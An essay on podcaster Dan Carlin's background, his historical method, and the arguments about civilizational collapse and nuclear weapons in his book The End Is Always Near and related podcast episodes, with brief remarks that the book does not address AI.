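# Dan Carlin on civilizational collapse, nuclear weapons and AI

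## Who Dan Carlin is and how he uses history

Dan Carlin (born 1965) is an American podcaster and political commentator. He hosts *Hardcore History*, a show about wars, empires and disasters whose episodes often run past four hours, and he wrote *The End Is Always Near* (2019), about whether modern civilization could fall as earlier ones did. He treats nuclear weapons as the main test of whether humanity can live with its own inventions. He has also made a few remarks about artificial intelligence, most of them after the book. Carlin came to these subjects from broadcasting, and what he disliked about it influenced much of how he argues.

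### From television news to podcasts

Carlin earned a history degree from the University of Colorado Boulder in 1989. Robert Pois, who taught modern German history there, influenced him deeply, according to CU Boulder's *Podcaster of the Past* (2019). Carlin then worked in television news in Los Angeles and moved to Eugene, Oregon, in 1992 for a job as a television reporter. In Eugene Weekly's *Living History* (2014), he explained that he stayed because he hated the idea of moving to a bigger city every couple of years, which was how reporters won promotion.

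By the mid-1990s he had a show on conservative talk radio, where he was an odd fit. Sankin, in *‘Hardcore History’ host Dan Carlin dissects the ‘grand karmic joke’*, describes a host much more interested in how empires rise and break apart than in the latest polling numbers. Carlin told the online magazine Merion West that when he started, the law let an owner hold only a few stations, and the boss was probably in the building. After the Telecommunications Act of 1996 loosened those limits, three or four corporations bought almost all the stations, and hosts began taking orders from program directors several states away who were trying to run hundreds of stations at once.

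The managers wanted "heat" from Carlin, which he understood to mean division. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dan Carlin* (2020), he told Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts a long interview show, that a program director would yell at him after each broadcast to create more of it. He said the managers wanted engaged listeners and were not partisans of either side. The format gave a host very little time to engage them, because the audience changed every fifteen minutes or so. The managers told him that a listener had to know where he stood on every issue within five minutes of tuning in. A host can only manage that by holding a standard set of opinions, so that anyone who hears his view on one subject can guess the rest. Carlin had no such set, and he also wanted an hour and a half or two hours to build an argument, with the same listener following all the way through. A podcast let him do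 that.

This is Carlin's memory of his old bosses, and they might tell it differently. In his telling, nobody at the station set out to split the country, and division was a byproduct of how the stations made money. The same kind of explanation recurs in his history.

Around 1999 Carlin and six partners started a company to promote what they called "amateur content", and his job was to sell the idea to investors. He argued that if people made millions of pieces of content every week, a small percentage would be good. The investors replied that anyone good would already be getting paid, and none of them put in money. In 2005 he turned his old radio show into a political podcast, *Common Sense*. He released the first episode of *Hardcore History*, which was sixteen minutes long, in July 2006.

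Carlin's episodes grew longer over time. *Blueprint for Armageddon*, his series on the First World War, came out between 2013 and 2015 in six parts totaling about 23 hours. He now releases an episode every several months at best. Listeners have paid for the work through donations and purchases of old episodes. He told the magazine Reason in 2024 that most of the shows carry no advertising because he dislikes being a pitchman. He has therefore largely escaped the commercial pressure he complained of in radio, though he still has to please the listeners who fund him.

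Figures for the size of that audience are inconsistent. In December 2014 the online version of the Eugene Weekly interview gave *Hardcore History* almost 70 million downloads in total, while the print version gave it almost 3 million. The larger number is more consistent with the 350,000-plus downloads the show drew in a single day in May 2015. *Common Sense* was getting about 700,000 downloads an episode in 2016. The analytics firm Podtrac ranked *Hardcore History* fifth among all podcasts by downloads in 2017, and by 2020 its total had passed 100 million. CU Boulder's 2025 interview, *What’s more hardcore than history?*, puts it at millions of downloads per episode. By September 2026 the biggest history podcast was *The Rest Is History*, a British show with some 30 million downloads and streams a month, according to McRedmond's *Have podcasts killed the ‘Dad book’?* (2026).

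### A fan of history

Carlin says constantly that he is not a historian. At first he thought this ruled out a history podcast altogether. When a relative suggested that he make one, he answered that you had to be a historian to do that, and she said she hadn't realized you had to be a historian to tell stories. He kept the disclaimer anyway. In 2023, in the Last Podcast on the Left's *Hardcore Historians, an Interview with Dan Carlin*, he was still calling himself "a fan of history, not a historian". (Merion West introduced him as a historian all the same.)

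Because Carlin had no credentials, he read historians aloud on the show to borrow their authority, a device he calls "audio footnotes". He then began quoting other historians who disagreed with the first ones, and found that the audience enjoyed the disagreement. Many listeners had not known that historians disagree. He often presents the rival views without choosing between them, and he advises anyone who wants to understand a subject to read a couple of books that contradict each other.

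This method has limits. Carlin works without a script, improvising around notes of which quotation is on which page, and he throws a lot away, once six weeks of work. Russian listeners have told him that the Stalin of *Ghosts of the Ostfront*, his 2009 series on the Eastern Front of the Second World War, is out of date because of newer material from the former Soviet Union, and he agrees. A *Hardcore History* series is his reading of other people's scholarship as it stood when he recorded it, and he has a strong eye for drama, so the historians he quotes are a better authority on what happened.

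Carlin's own contribution is usually a question. "I don't really make pronouncements," he told Fridman. In the first episode, *Alexander Versus Hitler*, he asked whether Alexander the Great would be the worse man if he conquered only to glorify himself while Hitler believed he was acting for the good of the German people. Carlin doesn't claim to know, though he thinks motives count as well as results. He told Merion West that he likes questions of this kind because they have no answer. One of his favorites is whether some societies are tougher than others. He grants that nobody could measure toughness and that modern historians have good reason to mock the older ones who treated the idea as a law, but he still suspects there is some truth in it.

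### The historical arsonist

Carlin's five-part series on Genghis Khan and the Mongols, *Wrath of the Khans* (2012–2013), is the clearest example of how he works. He told Fridman that listeners don't need him for the story of the Mongols, so he added a second theme, which he calls the "historical arsonist".

Carlin took the idea from an earlier generation of historians, who argued that a society can become so bureaucratic, corrupt or stagnant that it can no longer renew itself. A conqueror then causes horrific suffering but clears the way for something healthier, as a forest fire does by burning off dead wood. On this view, Genghis Khan did later generations a kind of service. Carlin says historians seldom write this way any more, but he grew up on such questions and places them between history and philosophy.

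Carlin first asks who is judging. The fire may look like a good thing to someone born long afterwards, but not to someone whose family was in the forest.

He then asks why the Mongols would have wanted the benefits that admirers credit to them. The usual example is religious toleration, which Carlin compares with Roman practice. Rome mostly did not care what its subjects worshipped as long as they paid their taxes and stayed quiet, and the khans had the same interest in stability. Toleration was also a hedge, because if every faith in the empire prayed for the khan's health, the right god was bound to hear. Despite this toleration, an official could still ride into a town and take someone's daughter for the khan's household. Carlin says that crediting the Mongols with a liberal purpose is like painting a bull's-eye around an arrow after it has landed.

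Carlin usually avoids pronouncements, but he came fairly close to one when he told Fridman that the benevolent reading of the Mongols looks to him like a "rosy spin" by later people. He also cautions that little survives from the Mongols' own point of view, since much of the record comes through Persian and Chinese scribes. He leaves open the larger claim that the old order had to be destroyed before anything better could develop, which is hard to settle because nobody can rerun the thirteenth century without the Mongols. Considering the question still makes a listener weigh the later benefits and the deaths together, which is useful in any argument about the fall of a civilization.

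### Leaders and "trends and forces"

The idea of the arsonist draws on an older dispute about what drives history, and Carlin uses both sides of it. The "great man" theory holds that exceptional individuals drive events. The opposing view holds that the conditions of a period, which Carlin calls "trends and forces", would have produced something similar whoever was in charge.

Hitler is Carlin's main example of how conditions shape history. In the Fridman interview he lists those conditions: defeat in the First World War, reparations, inflation and depression, the French occupation of the Ruhr, and a republic that many Germans thought their enemies had imposed. An average German could back a discredited government, the communists or the Nazis. Carlin says Hitler would have failed in 1913 because German institutions were still strong enough to crush him. If someone had removed him later, the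 same trends and forces would have remained. Carlin asks whether somebody else would then have taken the same opportunity, but he doesn't answer. Yet in the same conversation he says that France could probably have brought Hitler down by sending troops when he remilitarized the Rhineland, which would mean that a good deal depended on one decision by a few people.

Carlin uses Genghis Khan to show how much a leader can matter. The peoples of the Eurasian steppe had fought as mounted archers for many centuries before him, and Carlin describes the Mongols as simply the latest in a long line of nomadic confederacies. Chinese and Byzantine diplomats knew the danger and paid some tribes to fight others so that the tribes would never unite. In the view Carlin reports and largely shares, Genghis Khan made the difference because he could unite them. Fridman suggested that the times molded Hitler while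 Genghis Khan molded his times, and Carlin agreed. Carlin gives John F. Kennedy similar weight for his part in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He is much less impressed by Alexander, who inherited the best army of his day from his father, Philip.

Carlin never turns these cases into a theory. Together, they suggest that conditions determine what is possible in a period and that leaders sometimes determine which of the possible things happens. That idea is sensible but much easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. Carlin does apply it to the present. The Los Angeles Times' *Political podcaster Dan Carlin has an unusual spin on rage* (2016) reported that, after the Brexit vote, he warned his *Common Sense* audience about societies that give people the vote and then ignore too many of their needs for too long, saying of those people that "they will kill you".

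### Collapse, existential risk and analogy

Carlin connects the Mongols and Weimar Germany to the present by *historical analogy*, which means reasoning from a past case to a present one on the ground that they are alike in the ways that matter. He told Fridman why this should work: "History doesn't repeat, but it has a constant, and the constant is us." In his view, people now have the same loves, hatreds, greed and envy as people in antiquity, so similar things tend to happen when they live in similar systems. This is why Americans keep seeing their own republic in the Roman one.

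The human half of that argument is weaker than it sounds. In the 2025 interview with CU Boulder, Carlin imagined sending a newborn from a modern hospital back to a society that enjoyed public executions, where the child would grow up to enjoy them too. That is a good argument for a common human nature, but it also means that the same nature produces very different conduct in different settings, so the comparison depends mostly on whether the settings are alike. Carlin himself sees a difference between past and present settings. He said that a society that acquired a new kind of plow once had several hundred years to adjust to it, whereas now the next invention arrives before anyone has absorbed the last. He was talking about phones and Facebook, and he called their effect on society a big unknown.

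Analogy also works better for some disasters than for others. *Civilizational collapse* is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political order, population or technical ability, which need not kill everyone. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People often confuse the two, as Fridman did when he asked Carlin to bet on how civilization would destroy itself or collapse.

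The Maya show how a society can collapse without endangering humanity. In the ninth century the great cities of the southern lowlands, in what is now Guatemala and its neighbors, lost their kings and then most of their people. Tikal, one of the largest of these cities, has no dated monument later than 869. Yet Maya cities further north went on flourishing, millions of people speak Mayan languages today, and nobody in China or Baghdad knew that anything had happened. Humanity survived every collapse that Carlin or anyone else can study, or there would be nobody to study it. An argument from past collapses to human extinction therefore needs an extra step that those cases cannot supply.

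Carlin has a history degree, three decades in broadcasting and an audience in the millions, but he claims no technical knowledge. While complaining about podcast software, he told Fridman that he was not exactly "the technological wizard of all time". His background is useful for understanding how people and governments have behaved when they gained new powers, but it is no guide to what an AI system can do, or how soon.

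## The argument of The End Is Always Near

In *The End Is Always Near*, Carlin (2019) asks whether modern civilization will ever fall and leave its cities in ruins. He made the book largely out of old podcast research. He told Big Think that his editors suggested laying out his past work to see what it had in common, and that the pattern he saw was "somewhat disturbing". The earlier chapters cover toughness, child-rearing, the Bronze Age collapse, Assyria, Rome and the barbarians, and epidemics, and the last two cover nuclear weapons and the bombing of cities.

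Carlin writes in the preface that he has "no argument", only loosely connected vignettes. But there is an argument in the preface, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People in past societies thought their world was permanent. The Egyptian whose mummy we dig up probably couldn't imagine it either.
2. Their worlds ended anyway, many times and in several different ways.
3. Nothing shows that our own world is exempt.
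4. So modern civilization could end too.

Carlin draws only the weak conclusion that there is "no guarantee" that things will stay as they are. He lists what might happen: something like the Bronze Age collapse, the sudden implosion of the superpower, a breakup like Rome's, a pandemic, a nuclear war or an environmental disaster. He doesn't give a date or probability for any of them, so his reasoning doesn't support the "near" in his title.

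Not all past peoples felt permanent. Livy, whom Carlin cites, thought luxury was corrupting Rome, and the Norse told of a final battle, Ragnarok. In a March 2020 interview, Rank's *Why Dan Carlin Believes That The End is Always Near*, Carlin said one could make a decent case that apocalyptic fear is hard-wired into a species that lived so long on the edge of disaster. This doesn't undermine the argument, which requires only that people's sense of safety be a poor guide to how safe they are. People have been complacent before disasters and have also predicted many ends that never came.

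The claim that nothing exempts us is harder to defend. Carlin sees two possibilities. Either great epidemics and great wars will return and our cities will end up as ruins, as has always happened, or we will be the first people to escape all that. He finds both outcomes hard to imagine. But epidemics and wars are separate questions, and someone could reasonably believe that vaccines have changed epidemics for good while great powers remain as likely to fight as ever.

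### Hardship and toughness

Carlin starts with his old question of whether hard times make people tougher. He asks readers to imagine the United States at war with a copy of itself. The two sides have the same population, economy and weapons, but the enemy are the readers' own grandparents, who lived through the Depression and then fought the Second World War. For illustration, he supposes that seven in ten of that generation might count as tough, against two in ten of Generation X. He wants readers to wonder whether they could bear the losses of such a war, and whether they could inflict them.

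Carlin's main historical example is Sparta. Following the historian Chester Starr, he says the state took boys from their families at seven, underfed them and trained them for war, but Spartans later grew fond of luxury and became less formidable. He says the Spartans of 280 BC would definitely have lost to those of 480 BC. That may be true, but softness is a poor explanation for it. Spartan citizens could train full-time because a much larger unfree population, the helots, farmed for them, and the number of citizens shrank over time. Herodotus gives about 8,000 for 480 BC, and Aristotle says the number later fell below 1,000.

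Carlin himself gives a good counterargument, which comes from the German military historian Hans Delbrück. Delbrück thought that drill, tactics and organization make up for the toughness that civilized people lose, which is how Roman farmers and townsmen kept beating Germans who would have routed them in an unorganized fight. By 2020 Carlin was saying that toughness depends on context. His grandmother could spend eight or nine hours repairing something that a store now sells for two dollars, and he doubted that she would still need the skill. The case for collapse doesn't depend on whether modern people are less tough, since tough societies fall too.

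### The Bronze Age collapse

In the thirteenth century BC, several large states dominated the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East, including Egypt, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, the Mycenaean palaces of Greece, Assyria and Babylonia. There were also rich trading cities such as Ugarit on the Syrian coast. These states depended on one another. Bronze is made from copper and tin, and while Cyprus had plenty of copper, the tin came from much further away. The archaeologist Eric Cline says in Big Think's *The late Bronze Age was the last time our world was this connected* that their trade and diplomacy were more like ours than one might expect.

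Between about 1220 and 1170 BC, much of this collapsed. The Mycenaean palaces burned, and the Greeks lost their script. The Hittite Empire disappeared. Attackers destroyed Ugarit around 1190 BC, and nobody rebuilt it. In *Collections* (2026), on his blog ACOUP, the historian Bret Devereaux judges this the nearest thing to an end of civilization that the Mediterranean has seen. He considers it meaningfully worse than the fall of the Roman Empire in the West, though less complete than scholars once thought.

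The collapse is traditionally blamed on the Sea Peoples, raiders or migrants whom Pharaoh Ramesses III defeated in 1177 BC. He claimed in his inscription at Medinet Habu that no land could stand before their arms. According to Cline in World History Encyclopedia, early scholars based their theory on little besides that text. He points out that Assyria, Babylonia and Elam also declined, although they lay far inland. The inscription is also unreliable in its details. It lists Carchemish among the fallen, but a branch of the Hittite royal family went on ruling there.

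The evidence for drought is stronger. Michigan Public (2014) described research showing that the sea surface cooled, which reduced rain over inland farms, and pollen from the seabed points to a fairly rapid shift to a drier climate. An official in the starving inland city of Emar wrote home to Ugarit begging for help. Cline has moved toward this explanation. GW Today's *The Real Ancient Apocalypse* reported that he called climate change the "preeminent driving force" in the 2021 edition of his book *1177 B.C.* But drought can't be the only cause, since some states survived it.

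Earthquakes, rebellion and disease are also possible causes. These states had survived most such troubles before, so Cline argues that a "perfect storm" brought them down. In World History Encyclopedia's *The Mysterious Bronze Age Collapse with Eric Cline*, he says that between about 1225 and 1175 BC the disasters came so close together that each amplified the last, until the whole system failed. Carlin described to Rank one way this could happen. Drought in one place causes hunger, hungry people move, and their movement disrupts settled neighbors. That breaks the supply chains, and the region's trading economy collapses.

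This explains why states with different problems fell in the same period. But it is hard to test, because almost any mixture of disasters would fit it and the changes it must explain stretch over more than a century. Cline uses 1177 BC as "scholarly shorthand" for the collapse, much as others use AD 476 for the end of Rome.

When Rank asked what had happened, Carlin said nobody knows. He called the Late Bronze Age a "beta test" of modern supply systems, and he likes the theory that its system was rigid and had no backups. He also knows that the evidence keeps changing. Older histories emphasized clay letters that excavators found at a sacked city, apparently still in the oven, as if raiders had struck before anyone could send them. Carlin said the letters may have had nothing to do with the attack, and the feared raiders may have been local rebels or pirates.

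Carlin is less convincing about how complete the Bronze Age collapse was. Several societies survived it, although the blogger Brett Milam's *Book Review* (2024) quotes him as writing that "no other society in the world existed to pick up the pieces". Cline's sequel, *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), traces how differently each society fared, and Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended* highlights the Phoenician sea traders, who profited from the chaos. Metalworkers on Cyprus made advances that led to a regional iron industry. Assyria and Babylonia kept their social systems despite famine and plague. About four centuries after losing their script, the Greeks learned to write again with an alphabet they took from the Phoenicians.

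Cline also asks what the survivors of the Bronze Age collapse had in common. According to Science News, his answer is several backup plans for emergencies, solid defenses, reliable water and a contented working class. If he is right, a society can survive a shock that ruins its neighbor, partly because it prepared better.

Some scholars would go further and drop the word "collapse". The sociologist S. N. Eisenstadt claimed that no political system has ever come to a complete end. Cline answers in ASOR that the Hittite and Mycenaean systems certainly did, even though the Greeks kept the names of their gods. He seems right, because a palace, its scribes and its tax collectors can disappear for good while nearby villagers go on farming and praying much as before.

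### Assyria and Rome

Carlin uses Assyria to show that a superpower can fall quickly. In 689 BC the Assyrian king Sennacherib destroyed Babylon. Carlin, borrowing a comparison from the historian Gwynne Dyer, says the destruction was as thorough as a nuclear bomb's would have been. In 612 BC the Babylonians and the Medes did much the same to Nineveh, the Assyrian capital. When the Greek soldier Xenophon marched past the ruins two centuries later, he took them for an old city of the Medes.

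In the preface, Carlin warns that today's superpower could implode too, leaving a "huge geopolitical vacuum". When Assyria fell, however, the victors quickly filled the vacuum by dividing the empire between them. Babylon had itself been annihilated, but 77 years later it had recovered enough to help destroy Nineveh.

Milam reads Carlin as saying that a globalized world would absorb the fall of the United States better than the Bronze Age world absorbed its own losses. He objects that the United States is the biggest source of the world's connections, so its fall would hurt everyone. Carlin has argued both sides. In 2020 he worried that everything in a connected system depends on everything else. In a March 2024 conversation with Gillespie, *Hardcore History's Dan Carlin*, he wondered whether a Rome in touch with the wider world might have had "a China to relight the pilot lights". The Bronze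 Age collapse seems to support both views, since trade links probably helped to spread it and later brought writing back to Greece.

Rome fell more slowly. In passages that readers collected on Goodreads' *The End is Always Near Quotes*, Carlin describes officials handing out territory to the people who would run it once central authority failed. He quotes the historian Roger Collins as saying that the Western Empire "delegated itself out of existence". The empire could therefore end without its leaders choosing to end it. Carlin also cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who found that some overtaxed subjects welcomed the barbarians as liberators.

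Carlin asks whether Rome fell at all, or changed into something more decentralized and more Germanic. He leaves the question open for politics, but he is firmer that technical ability declined. In 2024 he pointed to aqueducts that crumbled after Roman times because people could no longer replace them.

### Epidemics and COVID-19

The plague passages describe how ordinary loyalty breaks down. Carlin quotes a witness to the Black Death, Agnolo the Fat, who wrote that fathers abandoned their children and that nobody could be found to bury the dead "for money or friendship". Yet the Black Death is an awkward example of collapse. It killed between a third and more than half of Europe's people, but the kingdoms of England and France survived and soon resumed their war.

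Carlin wrote that most people now regard an epidemic on the scale of past ones as science fiction. COVID-19 struck within a few months of publication. He told Gillespie that he had felt no satisfaction at having thought about it first, and that he had been one of the last to say the world was vulnerable. Others had been giving warnings for years, and there had been near misses such as avian flu. His publisher had rushed him; otherwise he would have released the book two months after the virus arrived, which would have ruined the chapter.

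The pandemic supports his point about complacency but not his larger fear. It killed more than seven million people by official counts, under a tenth of one percent of humanity, and scientists had vaccines within a year. In March 2020 Carlin told Rank that the time to panic would be when rules stopped truckers from delivering goods, because the situation would then begin to look like the Bronze Age. Shortages followed in many places, but the trucks mostly kept running. Modern supply chains had more slack than the "beta test" comparison suggests, at least against a disease this mild by historical standards.

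### AI and other new technology

No chapter of the book deals with AI, and it is missing from the preface's list of things that could go wrong. The closest passage is a question in the preface: "Can we handle the power of our weapons without destroying ourselves?" Carlin means nuclear weapons above all. The newer technology in his opening chapter is also military: the drones and cruise missiles that let Western armies fight Afghans who may well be tougher. Anyone who cites the book as a warning about AI is extending Carlin's argument. The premodern cases offer little support for doing so, because none of those societies fell to something it had invented.

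Carlin also asks in the preface whether technology and knowledge can go backward. He distrusts the word "progress", and Gillespie, in *Hardcore History's Dan Carlin on Why The End Is Always Near*, quotes him as writing that the idea "is not without bias". In 2024 Carlin connected this question with *Global Catastrophic Risks*, co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had always taken an existential threat to mean extinction, but learned from Bostrom's introduction that the term also covers permanent ruin. His example was a nuclear war after which nobody could ever reach the moon again.

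Rome and Mycenaean Greece show that the loss can happen, but not that it could be permanent, because in both cases people eventually recovered what they had lost and went well beyond it. Carlin partly concedes this when he compares Rome, or China at its height, to a match that went out before somebody finally got the fire going.

### "70/30"

Carlin told Gillespie that he doesn't hold a strictly cyclical theory of history. He thinks only that nothing, good or bad, lasts forever. Americans of the past century have lived in one of the best times and places in history, so he expects change to make things worse, "just because we've had it so good so long". He suggested odds of perhaps 70/30 against the good times continuing.

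The remark was offhand, but the reasoning is common and worth checking. Let *x* be how good conditions are now, and *m* their long-run average. Suppose conditions tend to drift back toward the average. Then the best forecast for the next period is *m* + *k*(*x* − *m*), where *k* is between 0 and 1. If *x* is well above *m*, the forecast is lower than *x*, and Carlin is right to expect a decline.

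Now suppose that conditions follow a lasting upward trend, with an average gain of *g* each period. The forecast is then *x* + *g*, and a long good run is what we would expect to see. Seventy good years fit either account, so to tell which is true you need to know what produced the run, not just how long it lasted.

The answer differs from one part of life to another. Carlin's best example is the balance of power. Before each world war there were between four and six major powers. He regards the later dominance of one or two as a temporary result of the Second World War, which left the United States as the only great power with an undamaged economy. A return to several major powers is a reasonable guess.

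Smallpox, by contrast, has killed nobody since its eradication in 1980, after killing 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century by the book's figures. Its death rate has no average to return to, although someone could still release the virus from a laboratory. A single figure of 70/30 can't apply to both cases.

A better argument available to Carlin is that small risks add up. He warns in the book against betting long term against "any of the four horsemen". If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This argument doesn't assume a drift back to an average. But the result depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance over a century is less than 10 percent, and we can't work out the right figure for an industrial society from the history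 of ancient kingdoms.

Carlin also compared the good times with being 58, when life is good but clearly won't stay good forever. We know roughly how long people live because so many have died, but nobody has seen a global industrial civilization end.

### Reviews and the choice of cases

Reviewers mostly liked the book for the reasons people like the podcast. Associated Press (2019) praised Carlin's sense of how "alien" past cultures were, and joked that he might have set a record for footnotes in a non-academic book. Clemens, in *BookMark*, found insight and some humor in it during the pandemic. Readers who want claims they can check will have a harder time, because in the toughness chapter Carlin never settles what toughness is or what evidence would count against his claims about it.

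Carlin admits that he is drawn to the apocalyptic, and a book about famous collapses will naturally make collapse look normal. The historians Will and Ariel Durant warned in *Is Progress Real?* that history is rich enough to support "almost any conclusion" if you pick your instances. To learn how often societies collapse, you would also have to count the ones that survived a drought or an invasion, and the book has no chapters on most of those.

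Carlin's answer, in effect, is that he isn't estimating how often collapse happens. He told Gillespie that the past is there "to teach us what can happen", and he mocked the habit of drawing firm rules from single cases, such as the rule that appeasement always fails because it failed with Hitler. One well-documented case is enough to support a claim about what can happen, and it doesn't matter that he picked it for its drama. This defense holds for the whole four-step argument as long as "could" stays in the conclusion, but it doesn't hold for the 70/30 remark, because a collection of the worst moments in history is the wrong sample for judging how likely decline is.

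## Nuclear weapons and the threats that need everyone to act

Carlin often returns to nuclear weapons, which might wreck most of the world's great cities in an afternoon, something no ancient kingdom's weapons could do. In *(Blitz) The Destroyer of Worlds*, an episode of almost six hours, Carlin (2017) asked what happens if human beings can't handle the power of their own weaponry. He had planned a show about the Cuban Missile Crisis, the standoff of October 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But he is "addicted to context", and the crisis doesn't come up until four and a half hours in, according to a student-newspaper review (Dahan, 2017). Carlin's book covers the same subject in its last two chapters, "The Quick and the Dead" and "The Road to Hell".

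Carlin's two main claims are that the bomb arrived before anyone had institutions that could manage it, and that by then decent people had already got used to killing civilians in huge numbers.

### From precision bombing to burning cities

The governments that later burned whole cities held back at the start of the Second World War. The British air force spent much of the first winter attacking warships and dropping leaflets on Germany. It lost too many aircraft in daylight raids, so it switched to flying at night, when its crews could hardly find a factory. In 1941 a British official checked the crews' photographs and found that only about a third of those who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The crews could still hit a city, and in February 1942 the air force received orders to aim at the morale of German civilians.

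Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, traced this escalation for RAND, an American research organization, as a possible guide to how restraint might fail in a later war. The Americans had stricter ideas about targeting civilians, but they also abandoned much of their restraint. In a passage on Goodreads, Carlin writes that they had designed a precision air force because the prewar public wouldn't accept the targeting of women and children, and that by 1944 the same people "had largely shed those concerns". In March 1945, American planes burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed roughly 100,000 people. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes the whole process as "gradual accumulation", in which small decisions led to big consequences that seemed inevitable.

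In *(BLITZ) Logical Insanity*, Carlin discussed the morality of the atomic bombings and spent much of the episode on the early history of strategic bombing. Each step toward the atomic bombings looked reasonable to people who had already taken the one before, though few would have agreed to the last step at the start. Carlin calls this "logical insanity", and he explained the divisiveness of talk radio in much the same way.

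He applies the idea to President Truman, who he thinks had far fewer options in 1945 than we like to imagine. The book quotes the historian Garry Wills, who argued that the public would have turned on Truman if it learned he had a knockout weapon and didn't use it while Americans died. Carlin also told Fridman about an old argument that building weapons creates an incentive to use them, and the atomic bomb had cost about two billion dollars.

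Carlin is persuasive about the pressure on Truman but less so about his options. Some of the scientists who worked on the bomb proposed demonstrating it before using it on a city, and some officials wanted to tell Japan that it could keep its emperor. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped on Japan without his express approval. The order came too late for the two cities already bombed, but it shows that a leader under this kind of pressure can still change course.

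### A weapon ahead of its institutions

In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned Washington of a nuclear arms race. According to a later account of their report in *Atom bomb*, a page of quotations on Pablo Stafforini's website, they expected the race to begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the weapon unless governments agreed on international control. They thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

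Governments have tried to control nuclear weapons together. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority over atomic energy, and told the United Nations that it had to choose between the quick and the dead. Carlin's chapter title echoes the speech. The Soviet Union refused the plan, under which it would have accepted inspection and given up its own program before the United States gave up its bombs.

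In *Dan Carlin six hour podcast on history of atomic weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a listener to Carlin's episode blamed Truman for taking neither of the two courses the listener considered sane: threatening war against any country that built a bomb, or making an all-out push for peace with Moscow. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also favored threatening the Soviets in the late 1940s, before he became famous as a campaigner against the bomb. I think the listener makes both courses sound easier than they were. The threat would have been hard to believe from a country that was bringing its army home, and peace needed Stalin's agreement.

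The book's account of the Korean War is more hopeful. In April 1950 a policy paper called NSC-68 urged Truman to continue developing the hydrogen bomb and to triple spending on conventional defense. Two months later North Korea invaded the South. Truman told reporters that the country was not at war, and agreed when one of them suggested the phrase "police action". Carlin thinks the great powers needed a way to deny that this was the Third World War, because a country would be much less likely to use nuclear weapons in a police action than in a war. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea, and Washington knew but kept quiet. The arrangement was absurd, but it helped keep the war limited.

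According to Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of The End Is Always Near*, Carlin argues that military technology outran the political and social structures that should contain it. That fits the 1940s well, but the structures later partly caught up. Advisor Perspectives' *Apocalypse Oracle* (2025), a review of a book on nuclear war by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, credits the START treaties with cutting the world's warheads from 70,000 to about 12,000. The reviewer adds that even another 90 percent cut wouldn't leave us much better off, apart from a lower risk of accidents. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026. Carlin interviewed Jacobsen about the book in 2024. The blogger Milan (2024) wrote in *The nuclear razor's edge* that our whole world can end in a couple of hours.

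### Deterrence and the submarine B-59

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Suppose a government would gain *B* from striking first but lose *C* if the other side retaliated, which would happen with probability *p*. It has reason to hold back as long as *pC* is greater than *B*. With nuclear weapons, *C* is so large that even a small chance of retaliation should be enough to deter an attack. Each side therefore tries to make sure some of its weapons would survive a first strike. When both sides succeed, the result is called mutually assured destruction.

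Skeptic quotes Robert McNamara, the former US defense secretary, who judged in 1968 that being able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry would deter Moscow. The magazine puts this at 25 to 32 million dead, but it seems to have counted only Russia. The whole Soviet Union had nearly 240 million people, so the toll would have been about 48 to 60 million.

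Philosophy Talk's *The Doomsday Doctrine* (2019) asks how we should judge planning for annihilation if annihilation itself would be monstrous. Defenders of deterrence answer that the threat prevents the killing. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, so somebody has to be ready to carry it out.

Carlin uses the common name "Long Peace" for the decades since 1945, in which the great powers have fought no war on the scale of the world wars. Deterrence probably deserves some of the credit, but it depends on people knowing what is happening and having time to think. The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 had neither that knowledge nor that time on 27 October 1962.

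American destroyers hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the torpedo readied, but Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Other veterans dispute how close the captain came to firing. If the usual account is right, deterrence had already failed, because the captain thought he was fighting back. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear security, brought up Arkhipov in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

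### Russell's tightrope

In their November 2020 interview, after he and Carlin had discussed how Nazi Germany weakened itself by driving out Einstein and other Jewish scientists, Fridman offered a hopeful theory from his father, a physicist. His father thinks that the more evil people are, the less able they are to do great harm. He thinks terrorists have never set off a nuclear weapon because people consumed by hatred and conspiracy theories are bad at difficult engineering.

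"I straight up don't agree with that," Carlin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He pointed to Osama bin Laden, whose plan to fly hijacked planes into buildings still astonished him. He also said that terrorists don't need nuclear weapons, since someone who used a can of gasoline and a lighter in the right places often enough could bring down a society. He added that states had kept tight control of nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union fell, so the theory hadn't been tested much.

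Carlin has the stronger argument here. A hateful leader can hire competent engineers, as Hitler did for his rockets. Even if the theory were true, it would offer little comfort. Carlin writes in his book that if a nuclear war comes, "it won't be because that's what anybody wanted at the time".

Fridman asked why, in that case, we are still here after so many decades. Carlin replied that this was like praising a 150-year-old for doing well for one year. He then cited Russell, who said it is unreasonable to expect a man to walk a tightrope for 50 years.

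He was quoting from memory. In the 2017 episode, as Dahan reports it, Russell's line was that you may reasonably expect a man to walk a tightrope safely for minutes, but not "without accident for two hundred years". Most versions say ten minutes. People usually quote the line without citing any of Russell's works, so the exact wording is uncertain. Russell's *Common sense and nuclear warfare* is a firmer source for the same idea. It compares nuclear brinkmanship to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Russell thought statesmen might get away with this a few times, but that sooner or later neither side would swerve.

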